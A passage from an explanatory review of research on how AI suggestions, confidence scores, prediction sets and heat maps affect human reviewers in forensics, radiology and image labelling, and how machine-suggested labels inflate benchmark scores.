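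Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, investigated whether information from automated fingerprint identification systems (AFIS) biases examiners. An earlier technical report, Dror and Wertheim's *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, found that the systems did affect examiners, in some ways more than others. It also noted that examiners had no guidelines on whether to change their threshold for declaring a match when they used AFIS. They may need a stricter threshold, because a search of millions of prints is more likely to turn up a close lookalike than a comparison with a few suspects.

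One remedy is to shuffle the list and remove the scores. The examiner still benefits from the search, which has narrowed a huge database to a few prints, but can't tell which candidate the software ranked first. However, a shuffled list takes longer to review. If it has 15 candidates, including the right one, an examiner who stops when she finds the match will examine eight on average. In the original order, she would often need to examine only one if the software usually ranks the right print first. She might even have to compare every print in the shuffled list, because stopping at the first good match can lead her to accept a lookalike.

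Scores can also mislead people when none of the candidates is right. Stewart and Kukucka asked people to compare a face with three candidates, none of whom was the same person. In one task, similarity scores from face-recognition software appeared beside the candidates and influenced people's decisions. Shuffling the candidates would not have prevented this unless the scores were also hidden. Without scores, people could still assume that a list from a computer must contain the right person, so they would also need to know how often such lists don't.

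### When hiding part of an annotation makes it harder to check

Hiding an annotation's box may do more harm than good, because the box shows a reviewer where to check the annotation, whereas scores and ranks indicate how much to believe it. Bernstein and colleagues tested this with six radiologists, who read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer.

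The first session had no AI. In the others, the radiologists saw the verdict "normal" or "abnormal" from what they believed were different AI systems. The researchers had written the verdicts themselves, and 12 were wrong. In one session, a box also showed where the supposed abnormality was. The researchers also varied whether they told the radiologists that the AI's result would be saved or deleted.

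| Errors on X-rays with a wrong verdict | No AI | Verdict, saved | Verdict, deleted | Verdict and box, saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| False alarms | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

Wrong verdicts caused many more errors in every version, but the radiologists missed fewer cancers when abnormal verdicts came with a box. They also found more of the cancers that the AI had correctly called abnormal. A box makes an "abnormal" verdict easier to check, because the radiologist can examine the marked place and reject the verdict if the place looks harmless. Without a box, she would have to check the whole X-ray. The drop in false alarms from 86.0% to 80.5% fits this explanation but could be due to chance.

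The drop in missed cancers is harder to explain. The AI had called those X-rays normal, so they had no box in any session. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved the radiologists effort, which they could then spend on the unmarked ones. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the same X-rays for the fourth time, so they may have read them better or become more sceptical of AI.

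The experiment was also very small. The researchers excluded one radiologist, who had suspected the real purpose, and only four of the X-rays had a cancer that the AI called normal. The fall from 33.0% to 20.7% is therefore a difference of two or three judgements out of 20.

Radiologists still see the AI's result if it is going to be deleted, but anyone who later opens the patient's file can't tell whether they disagreed with it. The radiologists made fewer false alarms when they believed the result would be deleted (80.5%) than when they believed it would be kept (86.0%). They also missed fewer cancers, though that difference could be due to chance. Bernstein and colleagues think that radiologists are less willing to contradict an AI if a record of the disagreement could later count against them. The effect might be larger in a hospital, where a mistake could lead to a lawsuit. However,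 deleting the results would also make it impossible to check how often they had misled radiologists.

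## Does it help to display the machine's uncertainty or its reasons?

Software may give an image the label "abnormal" whether its score is 51% or 99%, and a reviewer who sees only the label can't tell the difference. Designers can add the score, list other plausible labels, or colour the parts of the image that most influenced the result. All of these leave the annotation on the screen, but they might help the reviewer judge when to overrule it.

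### What a score of 80% should mean

A score is *calibrated* when it matches how often the labels are right. Of 100 labels marked 80%, about 80 should be correct. If only 65 are, the system is *overconfident*, and if 95 are, it is *underconfident*.

Calibrated confidence scores aren't necessarily useful. Suppose two systems each label 100 images and get 20 wrong. The first gives every label a score of 80%, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a reviewer find the errors. The second scores 60 labels at 95% and gets 57 of them right, and scores the other 40 at about 58% and gets 23 right. It is also calibrated, but 17 of its 20 errors are among the 40 low scores, so a reviewer knows where to look for most of them. The other three may be harder to catch, because a score of 95% gives her little reason to check.

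Scores can also separate right labels from wrong ones without being calibrated. In one version of a task in *Learning to Trust* (2026), a simulated AI is usually right when its confidence is low and usually wrong when it is high. Anyone who took the scores at face value would usually misjudge its answers, but someone who had learned the pattern could tell right answers from wrong ones about 97% of the time.

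A calibrated score can become misleading when the mix of cases changes. If half of the images are abnormal, a score of 80% for "abnormal" corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 4:1. In a clinic where one image in 100 is abnormal, the same evidence gives odds of 4:99, or a probability of about 4%. The screen will still show 80% unless someone recalibrates the software.

### Scores beside a label

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, tested several displays on 302 raters, more than half of them dermatologists. The raters chose between seven diagnoses for images of pigmented skin lesions, first alone and then with help from software. When they saw a probability for each diagnosis, their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. It did not improve when they saw only the probability that the lesion was malignant, which doesn't help much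 in choosing between malignant diagnoses, or when they saw similar images with known diagnoses. Raters took an average of 16.5 seconds with the similar images, compared with 4.6 seconds with the seven probabilities, and looked at the images less as time went on.

Raters who disagreed with the software's top diagnosis switched to it more often when its probability was far above that of their own choice. This is sensible if large gaps usually mean that the software is right. To test what happens when the software is wrong, Tschandl and colleagues showed another 155 raters some images for which they had moved the highest probability from the correct diagnosis to a random wrong one. The median change in accuracy was +9.5 percentage points with the genuine probabilities and −6.3 with the altered ones. Raters at every level of experience were vulnerable to being misled.

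In the experiment, the altered probabilities gave wrong diagnoses the high scores originally given to correct ones. Ordinary errors might do less harm, because software often gives them lower scores than its correct answers. Nobody saw the wrong diagnoses without probabilities, so the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from the probabilities.

Experiments on other decisions have compared advice with and without a confidence score. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), people who saw the AI's confidence followed less of its wrong advice but also rejected more of its correct advice. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), by contrast, showing confidence helped people follow correct suggestions and resist wrong ones. People may also pay little attention to the score. In a question-answering task in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched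 answers, and the quality of its explanation mattered more.

Overconfidence can be hard to notice from a few cases. In a simulation in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), an overconfident assistant's answers marked 80% confident are right about 70% of the time on average. Ten of these answers would contain about three errors on average instead of the two that the label implies, and a user could easily mistake that difference for bad luck.

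*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) tested how miscalibrated confidence scores affect people who use AI advice. In the first experiment, people's accuracy gain was an estimated 4.7 points smaller with an overconfident AI than with a calibrated one, mainly because they followed more of its wrong advice. With an underconfident AI, the gain was 5.4 points smaller. In the second experiment, both kinds of miscalibration led people to reject advice they should have followed.

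### Confidence stated by vision-language models

Software can calculate a vision-language model's confidence from the probabilities that the model assigns to possible words, or a user can ask the model how confident it is. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) used the second method, giving each model its own answer and asking for a confidence score from 0 to 100. In 4% to 11% of cases, the model replied without a number.

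These stated scores are often unreliable. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, found them miscalibrated across several kinds of model and task, although models that reason with images were better calibrated. *Know What You do not Know* (2025) describes earlier tests by Groot and Valdenegro-Toro that found severe overconfidence.

A model's internal probabilities may reveal errors that its stated confidence does not, according to *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), a study of two small models on degraded images. But internal probabilities also miss some errors. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* describes wrong answers that have high internal confidence but barely depend on the image. For example, a model could give a high score to a caption that describes what usually appears in such a scene, even when the photograph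 shows something else.

A reviewer who trusts an overconfident score could reverse a good decision. Suppose a moderator puts the odds that a clip is real at 5:1, and a model calls it fake with 95% confidence. Suppose also that real and fake clips are equally common. If the model is right 95% of the time when it states 95%, the likelihood ratio is 19:1 in favor of fake, and she should change her mind. If it is right only 70% of the time, the ratio is about 2.3:1, and she should keep her answer.

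### Prediction sets

Software can also express uncertainty by listing several labels. *Conformal prediction* is a method for making such lists, called prediction sets, contain the right label at a chosen rate. Suppose a designer wants skin-lesion software to include the right diagnosis 90% of the time:

1. She takes 99 images with known diagnoses that the model did not see in training.
2. She scores each image as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis, so a high score means that the model did badly.
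3. She sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as her threshold, because 90% of 99 + 1 is 90. Say that it is 0.85.
4. For each new image, the software lists every diagnosis with a score of 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 15%.

If the model gives a new lesion a 55% probability of being a mole and a 30% probability of being a melanoma, with the remaining 15% split among several other diagnoses, the set is "mole or melanoma". If it gives "mole" 96%, the set contains only "mole". If it gives five diagnoses probabilities of 24%, 22%, 20%, 18% and 16%, the set contains all five.

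The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its score for the correct diagnosis is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of falling within the threshold, however poor the model is. A poor model produces longer sets. Higher coverage also makes the sets longer, as *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains. In *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* (2025), most of the sets for skin lesions contained only one or two diagnoses, but the coverage target was 80%, so the correct diagnosis could be missing for up to a fifth of patients.

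Coverage is also only an average. Among 900 moles and 100 melanomas, sets that include the right diagnosis for 873 moles and 27 melanomas would still reach 90% coverage, but they would omit melanoma for 73 patients who have it. A stricter guarantee against dangerous errors needs many examples. A hospital would need about 300 severe cases with no errors to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tested guarantees against severe errors in three medical imaging settings. The data supported an overall limit of 5% in two of them and a limit of 1% in none.

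The guarantee can also fail if new images differ from those used to set the threshold, as they might after a hospital buys a different scanner. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, built sets meant to contain the right label 95% of the time. The sets did so for familiar kinds of photographs, but only about 80% of the time when the researchers added heavy blur, snow or frost.

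### What people do with prediction sets

Even when a prediction set contains the right label, someone still has to pick it. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), which used cancer data, the sets contained the right label for 79.7% of the cases that a model had misclassified, so a reader could in principle correct all of those. But *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that there is no single best way to use a set. A radiologist can combine a calibrated probability with her own odds, but a set such as "mole or melanoma" doesn't include how likely each label is.

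Zhang and colleagues asked 600 online participants to each label 16 photographs, 12 of them corrupted, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. One group had no help. The other groups saw the model's top label with its score, its top ten labels with their scores, or a prediction set that listed the most likely labels first but gave no scores. The table shows how often people chose the right label for corrupted photographs.

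| Model's top label | Top label | Top ten labels | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Always wrong | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Wrong for nine photographs in ten | 41% | 30% | 51% |

When the top label was always wrong, people without help got 24% right, and people shown the wrong label did worse, even with a score beside it. Prediction sets helped because they still contained the right label for nine in ten of these photographs. In another group, the top label was wrong for nine in ten photographs. The prediction sets for that group contained 91 labels on average, and people did no better with them than without help (52%).

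When the top label was right, people were 10 percentage points less accurate with a set of labels than with a single label. The set gave them more wrong labels to choose from and no scores, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. If the loss stayed at 10 points and sets improved accuracy by 10 to 28 points when the top label was wrong, sets would beat single labels overall only if the model erred on at least a quarter to a half of the images, depending on the size of the gain. This model erred on 17.5% of familiar photographs, which is below that range.

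Shorter sets of labels seem more useful. On familiar photographs that were difficult for the model, people got 74% right with sets of about eight labels and 53% with sets of about 50, though the photographs with the longer sets may also have been harder for people. When people with sets answered wrongly on difficult photographs, the set contained a right answer about 60% of the time.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a clearer benefit in a task with only 20 labels. Participants saw photographs of household objects from unusual angles for 0.22 seconds each. One group of 50 people had no help, a second saw the model's top three labels, and a third saw prediction sets averaging 1.7 labels. The two displays contained the right label about equally often, and the researchers told participants how often that was. People were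 more accurate with prediction sets than with three labels or no help. Prediction sets also led to higher accuracy than three labels in two tasks that used text.

Most of the benefit came from sets with a single label, which indicate that the model is confident. Cresswell and colleagues did not compare these sets with a display of one label and a score, so that simpler display might have worked as well. People also had little chance to inspect the photographs, whereas a radiologist who can study a scan for minutes has more evidence of her own to weigh against the software's.

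Participants chose a label from the model's set 95% of the time, close to the 94% of sets that were supposed to contain the right answer. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that this may show well-judged trust, but the figures would also match if people rejected sets at random, so they don't show that people recognised which sets were wrong. With objects that the model often got wrong, such as bandages and batteries, people shown the sets tended to do worse than people without help.

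### Heat maps and written reasons

A *heat map* colours the parts of an image that most influenced a model's result. It might expose an error by highlighting something irrelevant, such as a hospital's marking on an X-ray. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 hospital clinicians, who assessed patients with acute respiratory failure from written details and a chest X-ray. Some of the AI predictions came from a standard model and some from a systematically biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations on the X-ray. Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The table shows how the predictions changed their accuracy.

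| Change in accuracy | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations reduced the harm from the biased model by about 2 points, which could be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points of extra harm to a 7.2-point reduction, so a moderate benefit is possible, but the explanations clearly did not eliminate the harm. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports Jabbour's view that clinicians need to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

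Heat maps also add little when predictions are helpful on average. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with AI predictions and 88.5% accurate when they also saw a heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant, and practice could explain it because the heat map always came last.

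A heat map shows which part of an image influenced the model's label, but not whether the model classified that part correctly. If a model labels a harmless scar as a tumour, the heat map may highlight the scar, which is where a radiologist would expect a tumour to appear. The explanation looks reasonable although the label is wrong. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists could turn on a heat map and still followed many wrong categories.

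Highlighting works better when people can easily check what it points to. In *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026), software answered questions about documents and highlighted the part of the page it had used. Participants could reliably tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If the software gives the total on an invoice as £450 but highlights the invoice number, anyone who can read will see the mistake. A highlighted shadow on a medical scan is harder to check, because deciding whether it is a tumour takes the same skill that the radiologist wanted help with.

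Written reasons can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and finally its explanation. Their accuracy rose to 49.8% after they saw the answer, still far below the AI's reported 76%. The explanation then raised their confidence but not their accuracy. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and others with 301 participants, in which longer explanations increased trust in a language model's answers but did not help people tell which answers were right.

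People can become more confident after seeing an AI's label and explanation, even when their answers get worse. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) had people classify news articles before and after seeing an AI's label with an explanation. Their agreement with the correct labels rose from 68% to 76% when the AI's label was right and fell from 26% to 18% when it was wrong. Their confidence rose in both cases. The design can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the label, but the explanation evidently wasn't enough to stop people from following wrong labels.

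Telling people why the AI is uncertain may not help either. In a text task in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their decisions at 5.78 out of 7 on average, whether they saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty or no explanation.

*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* describes some exceptions, in which lay readers of radiology reports who were wrong at first reached the right answer after seeing the explanation for a wrong one. The explanation may have drawn their attention to a relevant sentence or been so weak that it made them think again.

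*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only correct advice, so it can't show whether explanations make errors more convincing. An explanation that persuaded everyone to agree with the software would have produced perfect accuracy.

### Effects on wrong and correct annotations

No experiment described here compared all of these displays on the same images, so the table can show only the direction of each effect and roughly how strong the evidence is.

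| Display | When the annotation is wrong | When the annotation is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Number | People followed it less in *Are You Really Sure?* and *Engaging with AI* | People followed it less in the first study and more in the second |
| "High" or "low" confidence | Possibly fewer errors | Possibly more errors |
| Prediction set instead of one label | 10 to 28 points more accurate in Zhang and colleagues' experiment | 10 points less accurate |
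| Hedged wording | No clear drop in false alarms on mammograms | More marked cancers missed in at least one version |
| Heat map | Little or no protection | Little or no extra benefit |

The evidence on showing confidence as "high" or "low" comes mainly from *Deciding Fast and Slow*. The group that saw these categories also had extra time on low-confidence cases, and did no better overall than the others. Categories can also exaggerate small differences. If "high" starts at 60%, labels with scores of 59% and 61% will look quite different although they are almost equally reliable. The veterinary radiologists' reports showed a jump at such a threshold.

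Hedged wording has a similar problem, because "likely" can mean 55% to one reader and 90% to another.

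## What happens to datasets and benchmarks built from machine-suggested labels?

A wrong label in a dataset can affect every model trained on it. People who build datasets often use *pre-annotation*, in which a model labels each image, clip or text and a human annotator then accepts or corrects the label. The dataset stores the result as a human judgement. Developers use these judgements to train new models or as a *benchmark*, a set of test cases for comparing models. If the annotators followed the suggestions too closely, new models will learn the old model's mistakes, and any model that makes the same mistakes will score too high on the benchmark.

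### How a score can rise without a better model

Suppose a team labels 100 video clips as violent or harmless and gets every one right. Model A's labels match the team's on 80 clips, so it is 80% accurate. A second, equally skilled team sees A's label beside each clip. This team gives the same labels as A on the 80 clips that A got right, and accepts A's label on 10 of the 20 that A got wrong. A is 90% accurate when measured against the second team's labels.

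Model B is also 80% accurate, but nobody saw its labels. It shares eight of A's mistakes and makes 12 of its own. If the second team accepted four of the shared mistakes and six of A's other mistakes, B gets credit for four clips it mislabeled and loses credit for six it labeled correctly.

| | Score on unaided labels | Score on labels made with A's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 90% |
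| Model B | 80% | 78% |
| A perfect model | 100% | 90% |

A now looks far better than B and as good as a perfect model. If the annotators had accepted more than half of A's mistakes, A would have beaten the perfect model. In general:

measured accuracy = a + (1 − a) × g

Here a is the model's agreement with unaided labels, and g is the share of disagreements in which annotators adopt the model's label. The formula assumes that suggestions never make annotators abandon an answer they share with the model. Better models gain less, but the differences between them are also smaller. If g is 0.5, a model that agrees with 97% of unaided labels would score 98.5% and could overtake a rival that agrees with 98%.

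A's score would rise by the same amount if the first team had mislabelled those 10 clips and A's suggestions had corrected them, and 90% would then be the more accurate figure. To find out which happened, someone has to judge the disputed labels without knowing where they came from.

### Parsers scored on their own output

*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports this kind of test on sentences. A *parser* is software that analyses grammar by linking each word to the word it depends on and naming the relation, such as subject or object. Five trained students worked on 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, one student wrote an analysis from scratch, a second corrected it, a third corrected the output of the Turbo parser, and a fourth corrected the output of the RBG parser. The students making corrections did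 not know whether a person or a parser had produced the analysis.

To approve a line, students had to delete a mark beside it, so they couldn't approve anything just by overlooking it. (In the greenhouse gas experiment described earlier, it was rejecting a figure that took extra work.)

The table shows how often each parser gave a word the same link and relation as the corrected analysis.

| What the students had corrected | Turbo | RBG |
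|---|---|---|
| A person's analysis | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers scored the same when a person had written the first analysis, but each scored about four points higher than the other when students had started from its own output. In the formula, g was 39% for Turbo and 32% for RBG.

Each parser also scored higher when students had corrected the other parser's output, whereas Model B did worse. The parsers often made the same choices, and both had produced 424 of the 655 links that students approved even though the human-based analysis differed. A benchmark made with one model's suggestions may therefore inflate the scores of other models of the same type and make all of them look closer to human performance than they are.

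The fifth student then compared the results without knowing their source. Where the links differed, these judges preferred the human-based link to the Turbo-based one 64% of the time, and to the RBG-based one 61% of the time. The suggestions therefore seem to have lowered the quality of the labels while raising the parsers' scores. The preference was stronger for links that only one parser had suggested (78% to 79%) than for links that both had suggested (58%). Berzak and colleagues propose that people check the labels on which several parsers agree and label the rest from scratch.

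An influential 1993 study reached the opposite conclusion about a simpler task, labeling each word as a noun, verb and so on. Annotators who edited a program's output were faster, more consistent and more accurate than those who started from scratch. But nobody in that study corrected the from-scratch labels, while Berzak and colleagues had a second student check theirs, which probably removed many careless slips.

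### ImageNet labels that people confirmed but did not choose

ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, has been one of the main benchmarks for image recognition. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) explains that ImageNet's creators entered the name of each class into search engines, so every photograph came with a proposed label. Annotators then saw a grid of photographs for one class and selected those that contained the object. They never chose between classes and didn't know what the other classes were.

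Errors in suggested labels are easy to miss. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and a reviewer who sees a terrier labeled as the wrong breed will probably accept the label unless she knows dogs well.

Tsipras and colleagues had annotators look at 10,000 of the photographs again and judge several possible labels for each, one at a time. For nearly 40% of the photographs, annotators accepted another label at least as often as the ImageNet label. Even when they saw only one object, they often accepted as many as ten labels for it. They accepted far fewer when they had to choose between the labels. The search engines thus influenced the final labels more than the human check suggests.

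Models can learn the resulting quirks. More than a fifth of the photographs (2,156) contained objects from several classes. In 650 of these, most annotators thought the main object was not the labelled one. For example, photographs labelled "pickelhaube" (a spiked German helmet) often show a more prominent military uniform. Models still predicted the stored label much more often than they would have by picking one of the objects at random. This raises their score on ImageNet but may not help them with photographs from elsewhere.

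Some of the apparent progress on ImageNet may have come from quirks in its original labels. For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues collected new labels for the validation images, which researchers use to test models. The gains of recent models were substantially smaller on the new labels than on the original ones.

The re-examination by Tsipras and colleagues also relied on machine suggestions, because the possible labels were the original one and the top predictions of ten models. Annotators could not add an object outside this list, but they at least had to choose between several suggestions.

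### Pre-annotated video

Video annotators decide when an event starts and ends as well as what it is. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2026) tested how a model's suggestions affect these decisions. Eighteen volunteers annotated ambiguous clips from a collection of surveillance-style footage that includes ordinary scenes, crimes and accidents. Each volunteer divided ten clips into segments, named the event in each segment and marked it as normal or abnormal. For five of those clips, the timeline already contained the model's segments and labels, which the volunteer could edit, split, merge or delete. Six people annotated each of the 30 clips, for a total of 180 sessions.

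The suggestions cut the average time per clip by 23%, from 190 to 146 seconds, and 72% of the volunteers were faster with them. The table shows how the annotations changed.

| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between pairs of annotators | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Agreement with the consensus of all six | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Spread of start times | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Spread of end times | 2.10 | 1.21 |
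| Variance in the number of segments | 0.72 | 1.26 |
| Diversity of event labels | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| Diversity of normal and abnormal labels | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Agreement here means adjusted mutual information, which is 1 when two annotators divide a clip identically and about 0 when their divisions overlap no more than they would by chance. The spread is a standard deviation, presumably in seconds.

When volunteers saw suggestions, they agreed more closely on where events began and ended but differed more in how many segments they used. They accepted 24% of the suggested segments unchanged. They moved the boundaries of 65%, relabelled 50%, and split or merged 57% (many segments had several of these changes), but deleted none. Gutiérrez and colleagues conclude that the suggestions mainly made boundaries more consistent and caused no large shift away from the human consensus, but they do not claim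 that all meaningful disagreement survived.

Frequent editing doesn't rule out anchoring, because people who edit a segment still start from it. On average, volunteers' final boundaries were only 1.1 to 1.4 seconds from the model's. Volunteers might have come that close without seeing the suggestions, so a better test would compare the model's segments with segments volunteers drew unaided.

Assisted segments also grouped similar-looking frames together more consistently, with an average score of 0.41 compared with 0.28. But the similarity measure came from the same family of models as the suggestions, so the higher score may show only that people's segments had become more like the model's.

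### Less noise or lost disagreement

Machine suggestions can raise agreement between annotators whether or not the annotators saw the same thing. If two annotators both see a fight start but one clicks a second late, a suggested boundary that brings their answers together removes only noise from the dataset. But if one sees a fight and the other sees two friends playing, and the suggestion "fight" leads both to write "fight", the dataset no longer shows that the clip is ambiguous.

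In the video study, the closer boundaries suggest that at least some of the rise in agreement came from less noise. It is harder to tell whether people also stopped disagreeing about what they saw, because adjusted mutual information compares how annotators divide a clip and ignores the names they give to the parts. Two people who mark the same ten seconds, one as "fight" and the other as "play", can get a perfect score.

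The measure of label diversity has a different weakness, which is that it also counts variety within a single person's annotation. Gutiérrez and colleagues calculated it as the entropy of the labels, pooling all the annotators in each condition. Entropy is highest when a clip's running time is split evenly between the labels, so if everyone marks the first half as normal and the second half as abnormal, diversity is at its maximum for two labels although nobody disagrees. Annotators could therefore come to agree completely without reducing it.

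Comparing each annotation with the consensus doesn't settle the question either, because the consensus included all six annotations of the clip, both assisted and unaided. Suppose three unaided people put the start of a fight at 10 seconds, and three people with suggestions put it at 14. Both groups are two seconds from the average of 12. They would still be equally far from it if the suggestions had moved people by ten seconds. Each annotation was also part of the consensus it was compared with, which raises its apparent agreement. A fairer reference would use only other people's unaided annotations.

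Dataset builders often take agreement between annotators as a sign that labels are right, but this works only if the annotators are independent. If three people each get 80% of yes-or-no labels right and make unrelated mistakes, they will all agree on 52% of items and be right on more than 98% of those. If all three copy a model that is 80% accurate, they will agree on every item and be wrong on a fifth of them.

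### Subjective labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, compared suggested labels with the labels people chose when they saw no suggestions. They collected 7,000 annotations of text from 350 online workers (another version of the paper counts 410). The main experiment used 200 quotes from conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccines. Five workers read each quote and selected any of 20 themes that applied. Some saw no suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's suggested themes, shown as a plain list, a list attributed to AI, or answers already highlighted.

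| | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five workers chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's measured performance (F1) | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Quotes labelled "Basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |
| Time per quote | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |

F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of all correct labels that the model gave. A perfect score is 1. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so the whole increase came from changes in the workers' answers. The same happened with another model, Llama, whose score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when workers had seen its suggestions. By the earlier formula, the majority accepted at least two-thirds of the GPT-4 labels that it would otherwise have left out.

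The shift could also mislead someone who only wants to know what the speakers thought. When people worked alone, "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest of three personal motives for vaccination decisions. With GPT-4's list, it tied for second most common. A health department might therefore conclude that statistics would persuade more people than they would.

Some of the extra labels may have been right. With 20 themes, a worker can easily overlook one that fits, and a suggestion may remind her of it. If each of five workers notices a theme half of the time, a majority will record it for half of the quotes where it applies. If a suggestion raises each worker's chance to 80%, the majority will record it for 94% of them. Schroeder and colleagues had no independent expert labels to show how often suggestions helped in this way. Either way, an F1 of 0.79 doesn't show how well GPT-4 agrees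 with people who haven't seen its answers, which is what a benchmark of human judgements should measure.

The suggestions saved no time, although workers who saw them also had to answer an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. Workers here could add a theme with one click, so a suggestion could save them less work than in the video study, where it could spare people from drawing a segment. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident and thought they had understood the task better, but they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as workers who saw none.

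Machine suggestions can sway experts too. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts labeled paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India, using a list of 20 topics. Each expert worked on one interview alone and on another with GPT-4's suggestions. With suggestions, they read more than twice as fast, at 225 words per minute compared with 96 (one expert's times are missing because of interruptions). Their agreement with GPT-4 rose from a kappa of 0.44 to 0.72, and the share of GPT-4's labels that matched theirs rose from 44% to 71%.

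Suggestions may also have narrowed the list of topics itself. Before the experts assigned any topics, two of them had drawn up a list with the help of GPT-4's list, mostly grouping or removing its topics. They ended up with 12 topics, while the two who worked without suggestions had 27. All four then agreed on a final list of 20, which included five topics that GPT-4 had missed, such as policing and surveillance. Personal style may explain some of the difference, since there were only two people in each group. The rise in agreement with GPT-4 is more convincing, because Choi and colleagues found it for every expert and every interview.

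### When suggestions improve the labels

An earlier German experiment gives a more favourable picture. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021; a different Beck from the greenhouse gas experiment) had 21 students label tweets about government measures as "unrelated", "comment", "support" or "refute". Seven students saw no suggestions, and seven saw suggestions from a fixed model. The other seven started with the same model's suggestions, but in the second round the researchers kept retraining it on each student's own answers.

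On tweets that experts had already labelled, students without suggestions were right 71% of the time, compared with 91% for those with the fixed model and 83% for those with the retrained one. However, the model had learned from these tweets, so 94% to 97% of its suggestions for them were right, compared with only 68% for tweets that the researchers held back during development. The experiment therefore shows that students benefit from very good suggestions, but it provides less evidence about the weaker ones they would get for new tweets.

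Students accepted about 70% of the suggestions, and this share did not rise in the second round. Students with the fixed model changed 99 "comment" suggestions to "unrelated", and 101 "support" suggestions to "unrelated" or "comment". Beck, Lee and colleagues conclude that students stayed critical. But students who had never seen the suggestions would also have disagreed with many of them, so the corrections don't rule out that the suggestions influenced the students who saw them.

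The suggestions may have influenced the students' labels. The model suggested "comment" too often for unrelated tweets, and students who saw the fixed model's suggestions chose "comment" for 42% of new tweets, compared with 35% for students without suggestions. They chose "unrelated" for 33%, compared with 40%. The groups labelled different tweets and had only seven students each, so these differences could be due to chance.

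The researchers also trained new models on the students' labels. Those trained on assisted labels matched the experts' labels at least as well as those trained on unaided labels. Suggestions can thus pass on some of the experts' knowledge to novices. The test was partly circular, though, because the model that made the suggestions had been trained on the same expert labels.

Retraining the model on a student's answers could have created a loop in which the student accepts a mistaken label and the model then suggests it more often. The study found no general sign of this, but each student's model learned from at most 70 tweets labelled by that student.

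### Keeping some labels unaided

Labels made with machine suggestions can be useful for training but a poor basis for comparing models. A developer could set aside a random part of the dataset for annotators who never see a suggestion, and test models only on that part. With 1,000 such labels, she could measure an accuracy of around 80% to within about 2.5 points. If other annotators labelled the same items with suggestions, she could also estimate how much the suggestions changed people's labels. At Duolingo, annotators similarly recorded their labels before anyone consulted the model's.

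She should also store the original suggestions and the annotators' edits, as Gutiérrez and colleagues did. Otherwise nobody can tell later which labels people chose themselves and which they only approved.

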